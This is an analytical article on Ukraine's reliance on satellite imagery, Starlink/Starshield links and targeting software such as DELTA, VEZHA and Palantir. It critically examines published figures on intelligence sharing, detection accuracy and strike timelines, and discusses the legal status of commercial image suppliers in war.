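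RUSI's *Checkmate?* (2026) quotes Ukraine's Ministry of Defence as saying that 38 percent of ICEYE data "contributed directly to strikes". RUSI does not define "contributed". An image might have revealed an unknown target, confirmed a radio intercept, or helped planners route a drone around air defences. Even a picture taken after an attack could count if it led to a second strike.

The percentage also refers to data, not to strikes. One image of an airfield could help with several attacks, and one attack might use ten images. The two figures may cover different periods and sets of images, so 38 percent of 5,900, or about 2,240, may not be the number of images that led to strikes. Neither figure shows how many attacks would have gone ahead without the images.

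The figures do support the claim that Ukraine regularly uses radar images for targeting. Military intelligence has published examples, and the types of target suit radar well. A count of strikes in which an ICEYE image was the first sign of the target would be much more informative.

### Which targets suit satellites?

If a satellite photographs a lorry travelling at 30 km/h and the image reaches a soldier 15 minutes later, the lorry may already be 7.5 km away. It could be anywhere in a circle of about 177 square km, though roads narrow the search. A drone sent to the original coordinates would find nothing. After three hours, the lorry could be 90 km away.

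The wait for the next image is often a bigger problem than the delivery time. Fifteen evenly spaced images a day would leave gaps of 96 minutes. A soldier who asked for an image at a random moment would wait 48 minutes on average for a satellite to pass overhead and another 15 for delivery. A vehicle that stopped for ten minutes would have about a one in ten chance of appearing in any image.

The target would have to stay in place for 111 minutes for the soldiers to be certain of receiving an image before it left, because the next satellite could be 96 minutes away and delivery would take another 15. If delivery took three hours, the target would have to stay for more than four and a half hours. In either case, the attack drone would then need time to fly there.

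Optical satellites need daylight, so in practice their images are not evenly spaced. Even in clear weather, they leave a gap each night of about eight hours in June and sixteen in December. Radar satellites can fill that gap, but even 24 evenly spaced radar images a day, the most Modrzewski mentioned, would leave an hour between images.

Satellites are therefore best for targets that stay in place for hours or days, such as ammunition depots, headquarters, ships in port and parked aircraft. The New York Times reports that satellite images helped Ukraine strike ferry terminals and supply routes in occupied Crimea. Satellites can also show damage at places too far away or too well defended for a surveillance drone. An optical image clearly shows a collapsed roof but may not show damage inside a building.

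Tracking moving vehicles, small groups of infantry and guns that change position requires a drone overhead. A satellite might reveal wheel tracks leading into the wood where the howitzer sits under the trees, but a drone would have to check that the gun was still there. Satellites can save drones much of the searching, which matters when Russian jammers and interceptors destroy so many drones. Drones can also help to expose decoys, which include inflatable tanks and fake guns near the front and the outlines of bombers that Russia has painted on runways.

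Vantor plans to shorten the gaps between images with a group of satellites called Pulse, which it lists for 2027. They would photograph any place every 15 minutes, at a resolution of about 40 cm. Delivery would take another 15 minutes, so the newest available image would be between 15 and 30 minutes old. The satellites would catch more short stops, but they could not follow a vehicle along a road, because a lorry at 30 km/h could travel up to 15 km in 30 minutes.

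### Russia's satellites

Ukraine used space more effectively than Russia, Gleason found in a 2024 paper for the Center for Space Policy and Strategy, an American research centre. Russia entered the war with numerous military satellites and decades of experience using them, and most national security experts would have expected this to give it a significant advantage, according to Gleason.

Dickey and Gleason attribute much of the difference to how the two armies share information. Russian forces struggled to collect enough images that were useful on the battlefield, and their rigid chain of command was slow to pass on what they had. Ukrainian units communicated with one another more directly and could use software and images from many foreign suppliers. An older article in The Conversation also blames Russia's satellites, which it describes as having lower-resolution cameras and coping worse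 with cloud and darkness.

These assessments all date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them share an author. They do not show how many images Russia takes or how quickly they reach its troops. Russia has since launched more military satellites, including four in April 2026 whose exact capabilities are unknown, so the earlier weaknesses may have eased.

Poor satellite images would limit some Russian attacks more than others. Power stations and bridges do not move, so Russia can use old coordinates and needs new images mainly to check the damage. Mobile air-defence launchers and aircraft that switch between airfields are harder to target, because a day-old image may no longer show where they are. Closer to the front, Russia relies on its Orlan, Zala and Supercam drones to find targets.

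Russia at least controls its own satellites, whereas Ukraine depends on suppliers who can withdraw their images, as the United States did for a time in March 2025.

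## Who controls the satellite images, and what happens when access is cut or threatened?

Several parties can stop a satellite image from reaching Ukraine. The company that owns the satellite chooses its customers, and the government that licenses the company can restrict what it collects or sells. American law allows the government to do this through orders called limited-operations directives, according to *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), an essay by the researcher Raoul Cardellini Leipertz in Articles of War. Companies sometimes restrict images without an order. In April 2026, during the conflict in Iran, Planet Labs said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked it to. Vantor also restricted its images but said it was following its own policy.

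Governments are also large customers. The United States buys commercial images in bulk and shares them with allies through an online portal. Ukraine lost access to that portal in March 2025.

### The March 2025 pause

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine on 5 March 2025. President Trump had already frozen military aid after a public row with President Zelenskyy in the Oval Office, and wanted to push Ukraine into quick negotiations with Russia.

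On 7 March, Maxar, whose satellite-imaging business is now Vantor, confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to images from the Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery programme (GEGD). Maxar said the US government had decided to suspend the Ukrainian accounts. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency described GEGD as the main portal to commercial images bought by the US government (Zengerle, *US aerospace firm Maxar disables satellite photos for Ukraine*, Reuters).

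DW's *Ukraine updates* (2025) carried a correction saying that Maxar's suspension covered only the US-funded contract and that the company's other contracts continued. Some early reports had given the impression that Maxar had cut Ukraine off completely. Maxar also said that each customer decides how to share its images, so an ally with its own contract could perhaps have passed some on to Ukraine.

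American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March, and the United States agreed to resume its support. Users told Militarnyi the next day that GEGD was working again, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. The episode lasted about a week.

### Who felt the pause?

Soldiers along the front noticed little change. "My drones give me the intelligence," an artilleryman in Russia's Kursk region said in the Kyiv Independent's *'We will adapt' — Ukraine's soldiers say after US intel cut*, published days after the halt. Surveillance drones could still find nearby targets, and DELTA still worked. Few satellite images reached front-line units directly in 2025, so a gun crew might not have known which of its targets came from American intelligence.

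Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, also expected the front to cope. But he warned that Ukraine's own tools reached only "a certain operational depth", and that an army needs to watch its enemy's factories, supply routes and the places where troops gather. His warning is compatible with what the soldiers said, because a gun crew would not notice that analysts had missed an ammunition depot until the shells from it arrived, which might take weeks.

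A week was also too short to show the full effect of the cut. Depots and airfields don't move, so planners could keep using images they already had. The soldiers' reports are good evidence that Ukraine could fight for a week without American intelligence, but they are little help in predicting what would happen after three months. A cut would probably also do more harm at the front now, because some units have since begun ordering Vantor images themselves.

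Accounts conflict on how the gap affected long-range strikes. The Ukrainian military analyst Mykhailo Samus told the Kyiv Independent that planning would continue because "Ukraine has its own satellites". He was probably referring to the crowdfunded access to ICEYE's satellites, which had supplied more than 4,000 images by then, but ICEYE, a Finnish company, operates them. A January 2026 Euromaidan Press article that draws on the Financial Times reports that the gap "hit hard" and links American satellite data to Ukraine's long-range strikes. Neither account gives the number of strikes that Ukraine delayed or cancelled.

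The clearest danger was to civilians in Ukrainian cities. Viktor Kevliuk, a retired officer, said that Ukrainian air-defence crews usually keep their long-range radars off, because transmitting reveals their position. They switch the radars on when satellites warn of a launch. Without that warning, crews must either leave the radars on and risk losing them or switch them on late. Sweden had promised two radar aircraft that could see about 300 km into Russia, but they had reportedly not yet arrived.

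### European and Japanese replacements

France promised to fill any gap that the Americans left. Its main military imaging satellites are the three in the CSO system (Arhat, 2026, *France's Space Intelligence*, Militarnyi). CSO-2 flies at 480 km and takes images at up to 18 cm resolution. A tank that fills about 270 pixels in a 30 cm image would fill about 750 at 18 cm, enough for an analyst to tell a T-72 from a T-90 by its turret armour or to recognise some decoys. CSO-1 and CSO-3 fly higher and cover more ground, but their images are less detailed, with a resolution of up to 35 cm.

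The French satellite CSO-3 went into orbit in March 2025. France can now photograph any place in Russia or occupied Ukraine at least once a day, whereas gaps between passes could previously last several days. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has a dedicated platform for analysing CSO-3 images, under an agreement that Euromaidan Press dates to February 2025, before the American pause.

France automatically classifies every CSO image at its highest level of secrecy, which must make it hard to send one to a drone crew's tablet. Arhat assumes that France also supplies images from Pléiades Neo, two commercial Airbus satellites with 30 cm resolution. Operators can task them less than an hour before a pass, and the images can reach the ground within minutes through a laser link to a relay satellite.

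Three other French satellites, called CERES, fly in a triangle and locate radio transmitters by comparing when a signal reaches each satellite. They can find an air-defence battery when its radar is on, or help locate a headquarters from its radios, but only while they are passing overhead.

France has no radar-imaging satellites, so it gets radar images from Germany and Italy in exchange for optical ones. Both countries reportedly supply radar images to Ukraine too, though neither confirms it. Japan has also begun sharing radar images with Ukrainian military intelligence, the first time it has given a foreign country material this sensitive. ICEYE had 54 radar satellites by January 2026. British aircraft intercept Russian communications, and a billion-dollar NATO programme now pools satellite data from 18 countries.

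### Does France supply two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence?

President Macron made this claim in a speech to French military personnel on 15 January 2026, adding that Ukraine had relied mostly on the United States a year earlier. He did not say whether the two-thirds referred to images, reports or the targets that Ukraine went on to attack, which would be very different measures.

Kyrylo Budanov, who headed Ukrainian military intelligence until he became Zelenskyy's chief of staff, gave figures that are hard to reconcile with Macron's. He said that without the images the United States provides as assistance, Ukraine would have 15 to 17 percent fewer optical images and about 46 percent fewer radar images. He called that loss "difficult, but not critical". But Ukraine also buys many American images, and Budanov said the supply would fall "almost to zero" if Washington blocked those contracts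 too.

That last phrase may be an exaggeration, since the French, Japanese and ICEYE images would presumably continue. Budanov had a reason to emphasise the danger, and Macron had a reason to advertise French independence. Still, Budanov ran the agency that received the images, and he separated free images from paid ones. Macron's figure might be right for the intelligence that governments give Ukraine, but it is very unlikely to be right for all the intelligence it uses.

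A share of the total would also be a poor measure of dependence. American satellites orbiting at 36,000 km can detect a ballistic missile soon after launch by the heat of its engines. No European country has an equivalent, according to Arhat. A launch warning may be only a few lines of text and add little to a count of intelligence reports, but France cannot replace it. A Western official told the Financial Times that Ukraine could greatly reduce its reliance on American intelligence "within months". That seems more achievable for images than for missile warnings.

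### What does the United States share now?

According to Livingstone's *'Everybody loves a winner'* (2026), American intelligence sharing was back at full strength by August 2026. Ukraine was then hitting Russia's oil industry with medium- and long-range drones. Two months later, the United States threatened to stop all intelligence sharing at once if Ukraine kept attacking refineries, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*.

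On 12 October, five Russian missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens sounded. A senior Ukrainian official said the Americans denied cutting off the warnings and claimed not to have seen the launch (Hourani, 2026, *US resumes intel sharing on Russian missile launches with Ukraine, Zelensky says*). Two days later, Trump said that sharing was continuing (Raufoglu, *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv*). On 18 October, Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had received no missile intelligence "during ballistic attacks for three days", but that the sharing was now working again.

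*US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026) puts the gap at about a week. Both accounts can be right if Russia fired ballistic missiles on only three days of that week. It is less clear whether anyone ordered the gap. Satellites can miss a launch, but an accident seems unlikely because several attacks were missed in one week, just after a threat to end all sharing.

The latest evidence indicates that the warnings have resumed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *CIA continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine despite tensions between Trump and Zelenskyy* reports that on 23 October The Atlantic quoted a senior officer as saying the CIA was still sharing intelligence, including alerts about incoming missiles and drones. This does not show whether the Americans still help Ukraine plan attacks on refineries, the help they had most reason to withdraw.

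### Starlink and Starshield

Ukraine depends on another American company, SpaceX, to carry its data. SpaceX's Starlink satellites connect units to the internet almost anywhere, so soldiers can send drone video, open DELTA and receive satellite images. Starshield is a more heavily encrypted military version. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian pilots use it to fly interceptors into Russian attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front. At that distance, hills and the curve of the Earth would block an ordinary radio signal from the ground, but a terminal on the drone can still connect to a satellite overhead.

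On 14 October 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, reported that Starshield terminals now worked only below about 160 km/h. According to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), Ukrainian forces had received no warning, and some missions had failed. A drone can still fly faster than the limit, but its pilot then loses the video feed and control of the drone.

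The cap halved the speed of some widely used drones. At 320 km/h a drone reaches a target 200 km away in about 38 minutes, but at 160 km/h it takes 75. That gives a parked lorry twice as long to leave and Russian air defences twice as long to shoot the drone down. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h also cannot catch a faster jet-powered drone.

Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that full service had returned. The ministry said its monitoring showed stable connections above 400 km/h (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Commanders had reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026). The cap was back by 12 November, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026).

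Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for limiting Starshield for Ukraine. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, but said that Starshield was a matter for the US government. Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (h.ua, 2026), an automated news digest, attributes the Reuters report to two American officials and one Western official. It also quotes a senior American official as denying that Trump had made the request. US senators have demanded to know who gave the order, according to *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026).

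In November SpaceX blamed technical problems for the Starshield speed restrictions in Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. Military sources say the restrictions now apply only over Russian-occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 27 November). Zelenskyy had earlier said that they also applied along the front line, as UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions* reported. This pattern is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's explanation, because it would be strange for a fault to start at one particular speed and follow either boundary, whereas someone could easily have chosen such a rule.

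Where a limit applies also determines which drones it affects most. A limit over occupied territory doesn't affect interceptors over Kyiv, but it slows drones flying to Russian depots. Drones that navigate and guide themselves would need the connection less, which gives Ukraine another reason to develop them.

### The Russian satellites near ICEYE-X36

Russia may try to interfere with Ukraine's suppliers directly. In late May 2026, four Russian military satellites changed their orbits to match the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, one of the radar satellites that supply Ukraine with images. A satellite's orbital plane is the flat surface, passing through the centre of the Earth, that contains its orbit. Satellites in the same plane can still be thousands of kilometres apart, but one can then approach another with little warning.

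Tilting an orbit uses a lot of fuel. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.6 km per second, so turning it directly by only one degree takes a change in velocity of about 130 m per second. Juliana Suess, who analysed the manoeuvre for RUSI, therefore thinks Russia made it on purpose and probably wanted to do more than frighten ICEYE. Fear could have led ICEYE to move its satellite X36, wasting fuel and changing the area it covered, but the satellite does not appear to have moved.

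Suess thinks the most likely aim is electronic interference. A nearby satellite could intercept the data that X36 sends to the ground, or jam the transmission so Ukraine receives nothing. She doubts that Russia only wanted close-up photographs, since ICEYE publishes what its satellites can do.

She considers a physical attack possible but less likely. Evidence suggests that Russia can fire projectiles in space, but so far countries have destroyed only their own satellites, in tests. Russia might gamble that NATO would not go to war over one commercial satellite. A senior Russian official warned in 2022 that commercial satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation.

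X36 weighs less than 100 kg and probably has no defences and little spare fuel. Ukraine's best protection is the size of ICEYE's fleet. Losing one of its 54 satellites would reduce the fleet by less than 2 percent, although it might leave a gap in coverage of Ukraine at particular hours.

### When can an image supplier become a lawful target?

The law of war treats the people who work for a satellite company separately from its satellites and buildings. Civilians lose their protection from attack only for as long as they participate directly in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published an influential test of direct participation. An act counts only if it meets all three conditions:

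- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side by harming the other.

Suppose an analyst at an image company finds the howitzer under the trees and sends its coordinates to a drone crew for an attack that afternoon. The analyst is doing much the same job as a soldier who spots targets for artillery, and probably meets all three conditions. An engineer who keeps the satellite working does not, because that work is too far removed from any particular attack. Cardellini Leipertz similarly concludes in Articles of War that providing intelligence tailored to a specific attack may count as direct participation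 in hostilities, while general publication and pictures of damage usually do not. A picture of damage could be a harder case if the crew ordered it to decide whether to strike again.

The United States takes a broader view and also counts some acts that are integral to combat operations or that effectively contribute to an enemy's ability to carry out or sustain them. The argument is that modern attacks depend on information, and the person who supplies it may matter more than the one who pilots the drone. A narrow rule could let an army hand essential parts of its kill chain to civilians whom the enemy may not attack.

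The argument for the ICRC's test is that almost any work can help sustain a war. A broad rule could expose programmers, railway staff and arms factory workers to attack, though they have traditionally kept their protection while doing their jobs. Soldiers also need a rule they can apply quickly, and it is easier to judge whether someone helped with a specific attack than how much they contributed to the whole war effort. The narrower test seems better for companies that sell images to many customers, because it still covers the analyst who picks out the howitzer.

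Automation makes both tests harder to use. When a soldier orders an image through an app, software may assign the satellite, process the data and deliver the result without any employee looking at it. Under the ICRC's test, few people, if any, would have done something that was itself part of the attack. Under the American view, someone who knowingly keeps the service running for an army might count.

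Even if an analyst becomes a lawful target, their office does not automatically become one. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A satellite that takes targeting images could meet this definition even if farmers and aid agencies also use it. But destroying one satellite in a large fleet may bring little advantage, which would make a strike on X36 hard to justify legally. The legal case for striking a ground station that receives data from many satellites might be stronger.

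An attacker also has to weigh the expected harm to civilians and, where feasible, choose a method that affects only the satellite's military use. These requirements favour jamming the data over Ukraine rather than destroying the satellite, which would also scatter debris.

These rules do not settle whether Russia could attack a company inside Finland or the United States. Such an attack would also be a use of force against that country, and selling images to Ukraine does not by itself make the country a party to the war. Under the Outer Space Treaty, however, states must authorise and supervise their private satellite operators. Cardellini Leipertz wants governments to write wartime restrictions into licences in advance instead of leaving companies to improvise. This would give Ukraine a clearer idea of when it might lose access, but it would also give even more control to governments, one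 of which suspended Ukraine's GEGD accounts in 2025.

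## How does software turn sensor data into targets?

Satellite images, drone video and radio intercepts reach Ukrainian forces at different times and through different units. Before an attack, someone must work out what the data shows, where the target is and which weapon can reach it. Ukrainian units now do much of this work in DELTA, their shared digital map.

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka created DELTA during the earlier fighting against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Its drones could find targets, but the coordinates reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* in The New York Times (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). The group's co-founder, Yaroslav Honchar, told the newspaper that the army clung to paper maps for years. That changed after the 2022 invasion. The Ministry of Defence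 took over DELTA's development in 2023, and in August 2025 Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal ordered all levels of the armed forces to use it.

### From a sighting to a marker

DELTA takes in drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts, pictures from fixed cameras and reports from scouts. Users were adding information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month in late 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* An object is anything a user marks on the map, such as a vehicle or a troop position.

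*Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains how a marker is created. Andreasen is an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the military assistance mission for Ukraine. He describes an operator with 30 live drone feeds open in VEZHA, DELTA's video system. Avengers, the recognition software, finds a probable vehicle in another crew's video, and an alert flashes beside that feed. The operator checks the picture and classifies the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or just "unknown".

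The operator then publishes the object as a marker on a layer, a set of markers that users can switch on or off. The marker includes the coordinates, the time, an image and the name of the person or crew that reported the object.

Anyone with permission can now see the marker on a phone, tablet or laptop. Users can also set alerts for particular areas or types of object. The surveillance crew keeps watching the vehicle. Meanwhile, an electronic warfare team checks whether it recognises the radio signals, and a strike crew checks whether it has a drone in range. The commander responsible for the area can approve an attack without asking a distant headquarters.

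Other parts of DELTA organise the attack. Units use Target Hub to draw up target lists and assign strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real*. Drone crews book their flights in Mission Control, a spreadsheet-like tool, so that they don't jam one another or fly the same mission twice. They used it to plan about 106,000 missions a month in late 2024.

Andreasen contrasts this with the US Army, where a drone crew may report a location by voice and send a screenshot to a staff section, and soldiers then type the same coordinates into several systems. He wants the US Army to buy DELTA, so he has reason to emphasise its strengths.

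Some of the extra speed comes from checking less before sharing. One person looking at one video makes the first classification, and other units can see it before an intelligence team has reviewed it. Analysts can correct the marker later, and a strike crew can message the people who made it, but a wrong classification spreads as quickly as a right one. In Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*, President Zelenskyy complains that Russia manipulates information from DELTA, leading Ukraine's partners to believe Ukraine has lost ground its troops still hold.

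DELTA also stores its data on servers abroad, which protects them from Russian missiles but makes front-line users depend on the internet, often through Starlink. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian non-profit Dignitas, told CEPA that DELTA can work offline. A tablet without a connection still cannot receive new markers, so its unit would have an outdated picture. Many artillery crews also use Kropyva, a separate system that shares data with DELTA. When Shmyhal issued his order, it was unclear whether DELTA would become the main command system, according to Janes.

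### A soldier on a tree line

Méheut and Konovalova describe one attack from an underground command post of Ukraine's First Separate Assault Regiment. Coloured frames flickered over the live drone video. Green marked Russian equipment, blue marked Ukrainian forces, and orange marked anything hard to identify as either. Then a frame flashed red around a Russian soldier sprinting along a line of trees.

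A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into a computer, and a diamond-shaped marker appeared on the map for all nearby units. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed. The officer sent the location and a video of the strike to drone teams from two other units so they could try. Méheut and Konovalova do not report whether the soldier survived.

In this case, software highlighted the soldier and shared the marker. People entered the coordinates, launched the drones and told the other teams about the miss. The marker alone would soon have been of little use, because someone running at 3 m per second covers 540 m in three minutes. Unless a drone kept the soldier in view, the attack pilots had to search.

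The orange frames show that the software could not always tell friend from foe. The reporters do not explain how it classified this soldier as Russian. DELTA shows the positions of Ukrainian units, so the officer could at least have checked whether one was where the soldier was.

DELTA's records become more useful when a target stays in the area. Another officer clicked on the marker for a Russian howitzer and saw when Ukrainian forces had first spotted it, how many times they had attacked it and which units had carried out the attacks. A unit that had just arrived could use this history to avoid attacking a wreck or repeating a tactic that had failed. The regiment also found a hidden Russian artillery crew after DELTA combined scattered sightings that had meant little on their own.

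### VEZHA and Avengers

Ukraine's 411th territorial defence battalion originally built VEZHA, and the military connected it to DELTA in 2024. Late that year, its users were identifying more than 4,000 objects a day in video from hundreds of drones. The front now produces more than 50,000 video streams a month, about 1,700 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (October 2026). People cannot watch all of them, so Avengers checks connected streams in the background, mainly for vehicles and other military equipment.

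In September 2024, Ukrainian officials said Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That rate would total more than 600,000 a year, far more than Russia has at the front, so the figure must count many vehicles more than once.

Even with the repeats, 12,000 a week is about 51,000 a month, less than a tenth of the 600,000 objects that users were adding to DELTA around the same time. The two counts may cover different kinds of object, and Ukraine has updated the software since. But in 2024 people probably still found most of what was on the map.

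### What does "70 percent" mean?

On 8 October 2025, Shmyhal gave two newer figures for the software, 70 percent and 2.2 seconds. News outlets described the 70 percent figure differently. According to UNITED24 Media, the software identifies 70 percent of "unique enemy equipment units". Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* describes the figure as accuracy in detecting unique units, and RBC-Ukraine calls it "recognition accuracy". In 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* described it as the share of enemy equipment in VEZHA's video that the software detects.

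The 70 percent could therefore be recall (the share of vehicles found) or precision (the share of alerts that are right). Three invented systems, each checking video that shows 100 Russian vehicles, show how much the difference matters:

| System | Vehicles found, out of 100 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70 | 630 | 70% | 10% |
| C | 7 | 3 | 7% | 70% |

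If an operator took 10 seconds to check each alert, System A's 100 alerts would take about 17 minutes and System B's 700 would take nearly two hours. System C would waste very little of the operator's time but would miss 93 vehicles. "Recognition accuracy" could also have a third meaning, the share of detected objects that the software labels correctly, for example by distinguishing a tank from a lorry.

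Recall is the most likely meaning because it fits the ministry's own wording. But none of these statements includes a false-alarm rate, so Avengers' precision, or how often its alerts are right, is unknown, as is whether it is closer to System A or System B.

A recall of 70 percent would also cover only the vehicles that appear in the video, so a howitzer hidden from every camera would not count as a miss. Because the measure counts "unique" vehicles, the software may get credit for finding a vehicle in view for 30 seconds even if it recognises it in only a few of the 750 frames of ordinary video in which it appears. That is enough for an operator who needs one alert, but the recall figure would be a poor guide to how well the software could follow a moving vehicle.

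The figure probably applies only to daylight, since Shmyhal said that detection at night was still in development. It is also more than a year old, so the current software may be better. The ministry was still citing the figure in 2026, but UNITED24 Media traces it to a 2025 ministry report.

The ministry does not say when the 2.2 seconds begin. A computer can usually check one frame in much less than a second, so the time may run from the vehicle's first appearance to the alert. Either way, it is a small part of the time an attack takes. The main benefit is that nobody has to be looking at the right feed when the vehicle appears.

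### Turning speech and text into markers

When Griselda, the data-analysis system from the howitzer example, processes a radio intercept, it has to work from words instead of images. Suppose a Russian soldier says on the radio that the second gun has moved to the farm north of a village. The software has to find that farm on a map. If there are two farms north of the village, or the soldier used a code word, the software could mark the wrong place.

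Griselda also processes satellite and drone data, social media posts, news and hacked enemy databases. Besides DELTA, it sends results to Kropyva and several other military applications, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence*. Both that article and Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has developed a unique AI-based intelligence gathering system* report that this takes 28 seconds, but both repeat an announcement by the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov. The 28 seconds are counted from when the information appears in the system, so they exclude the time it takes to intercept the message and to confirm the finding with a drone.

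The AI centre of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has developed a chatbot called SPECTR that answers questions using data from DELTA and other software. In August 2026, commanders were about to start testing it for planning attacks.

### How much time does DELTA save?

Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said in a Business Insider article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025) that before DELTA, the average time between detecting a target and relaying the data for a strike could be as much as 72 hours, and that it is now about two minutes. Because he described 72 hours as both an average and an upper limit, it is unclear whether it was normal or the worst case.

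A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told The New York Times that the time between a unit reporting an enemy position and the first artillery rounds has fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five. That is about four to seven times faster.

Both accounts can be right. Myronenko may have been thinking of reports that had to pass through several headquarters, while the battalion officer was describing a unit that could quickly call on artillery. Myronenko's two minutes also end when the strike crew receives the data, before anyone has fired.

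DELTA cannot shorten the drone's flight to the target. A drone travelling at 100 km/h takes six minutes to fly 10 km. The New York Times writes that drones can hit anything that moves in the kill zone "within seconds", but this is possible only if an armed drone is already very close.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from software. In the 2025 Hedgehog exercise in Estonia, ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought DELTA with them. The drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day, though only in simulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CEPA. Andreasen, in his Modern War Institute article, describes a later exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian group stopped an American armoured brigade.

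The Ukrainians in these exercises had combat experience that their opponents lacked. In Germany, they also had authority to act without waiting for a headquarters. Neither exercise compared the same troops with and without DELTA. Andreasen thinks the main lesson is about organisation.

Other armies want the software. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use DELTA and will help build new features, according to *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026). It will not get access to Ukraine's combat data.

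### Is Palantir responsible for most of the targeting?

Palantir, an American company, sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services and businesses. Its best-known military product, Gotham, combines satellite images, radar and other sensor data, bank transactions and social media posts, then looks for links between people, objects and events. It might connect a convoy, a satellite image and an intelligence report that had seemed unrelated, as The Insider's *General AI* (2026) explains. Ukraine's military had begun using Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations by early 2024, according to a Time report that The Insider cites.

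Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in February 2023 that the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". According to Dastin (2023), a spokesperson added that the software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery. Neither gave a count, and the meaning of "most" depends on whether Karp was counting every tank that a crew finds and attacks or only the major targets that planners study for weeks.

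Shipovich's account suggests a narrower role for Palantir's software. She says it is good at displaying data, but that Ukrainians mostly use it at command centres with strong internet connections, and that DELTA is better for collecting data. Close to the front, crews find targets on drone video and share them through DELTA, as the First Separate Assault Regiment did.

Karp has since become more cautious. In UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview from May 2026, he says of Ukraine's targeting system that "parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them." The blog Events in Ukraine, which is critical of his claims, quotes him as telling a German audience that Ukrainians write and control almost all the code they use for air defence and targeting. He had reason to play down Palantir's control there, because German buyers might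 worry about depending on an American company. Still, both statements are hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023.

Palantir's role may be larger in long-range attacks. Meduza (2026) reports that Fedorov, who was defence minister in May 2026, spoke of integrating Palantir's technology into planning strikes deep inside Russia. Ukraine has also been developing its own planning system, Marichka. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) presents Marichka as a challenge to Palantir in the only area of Ukraine's military software that the company still holds.

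If Karp's claim refers to the number of targets, it is almost certainly wrong for 2026, because so many attacks take place near the front. It is harder to judge for early 2023, when fewer units used DELTA, but no published evidence supports it. Palantir could still have helped plan a large share of deep strikes, which are much less common.

### Russia's separate tools

In the early 2000s, Russia's Ministry of Defence began trying to connect sensors, commanders and weapons at every level through a single system, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026). It wrote detailed technical standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux. But a version for front-line units, which had entered production by 2018, had unreliable data links and coped poorly with jamming. CSIS blames much of the wider failure on state research institutes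 that were used to building missiles and other hardware, and on slow, often paper-based methods of finding out what users needed.

Russian soldiers turned to civilian apps. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streamed drone video on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among them and copied their locations, contacts and files. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many units continued to use it.

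CSIS found that Russia now prioritizes separate tools for particular battlefield problems. A leading example is Glaz/Groza, which connects drone crews to artillery. The drone operator places a crosshair on the target and marks it with one click. Glaz, an app on the drone's controller or a tablet, calculates the coordinates and sends them to a teammate using Groza. Groza then calculates the range, direction and barrel elevation for the gun, and an officer sends these to the gun crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the burst, and Groza calculates the correction.

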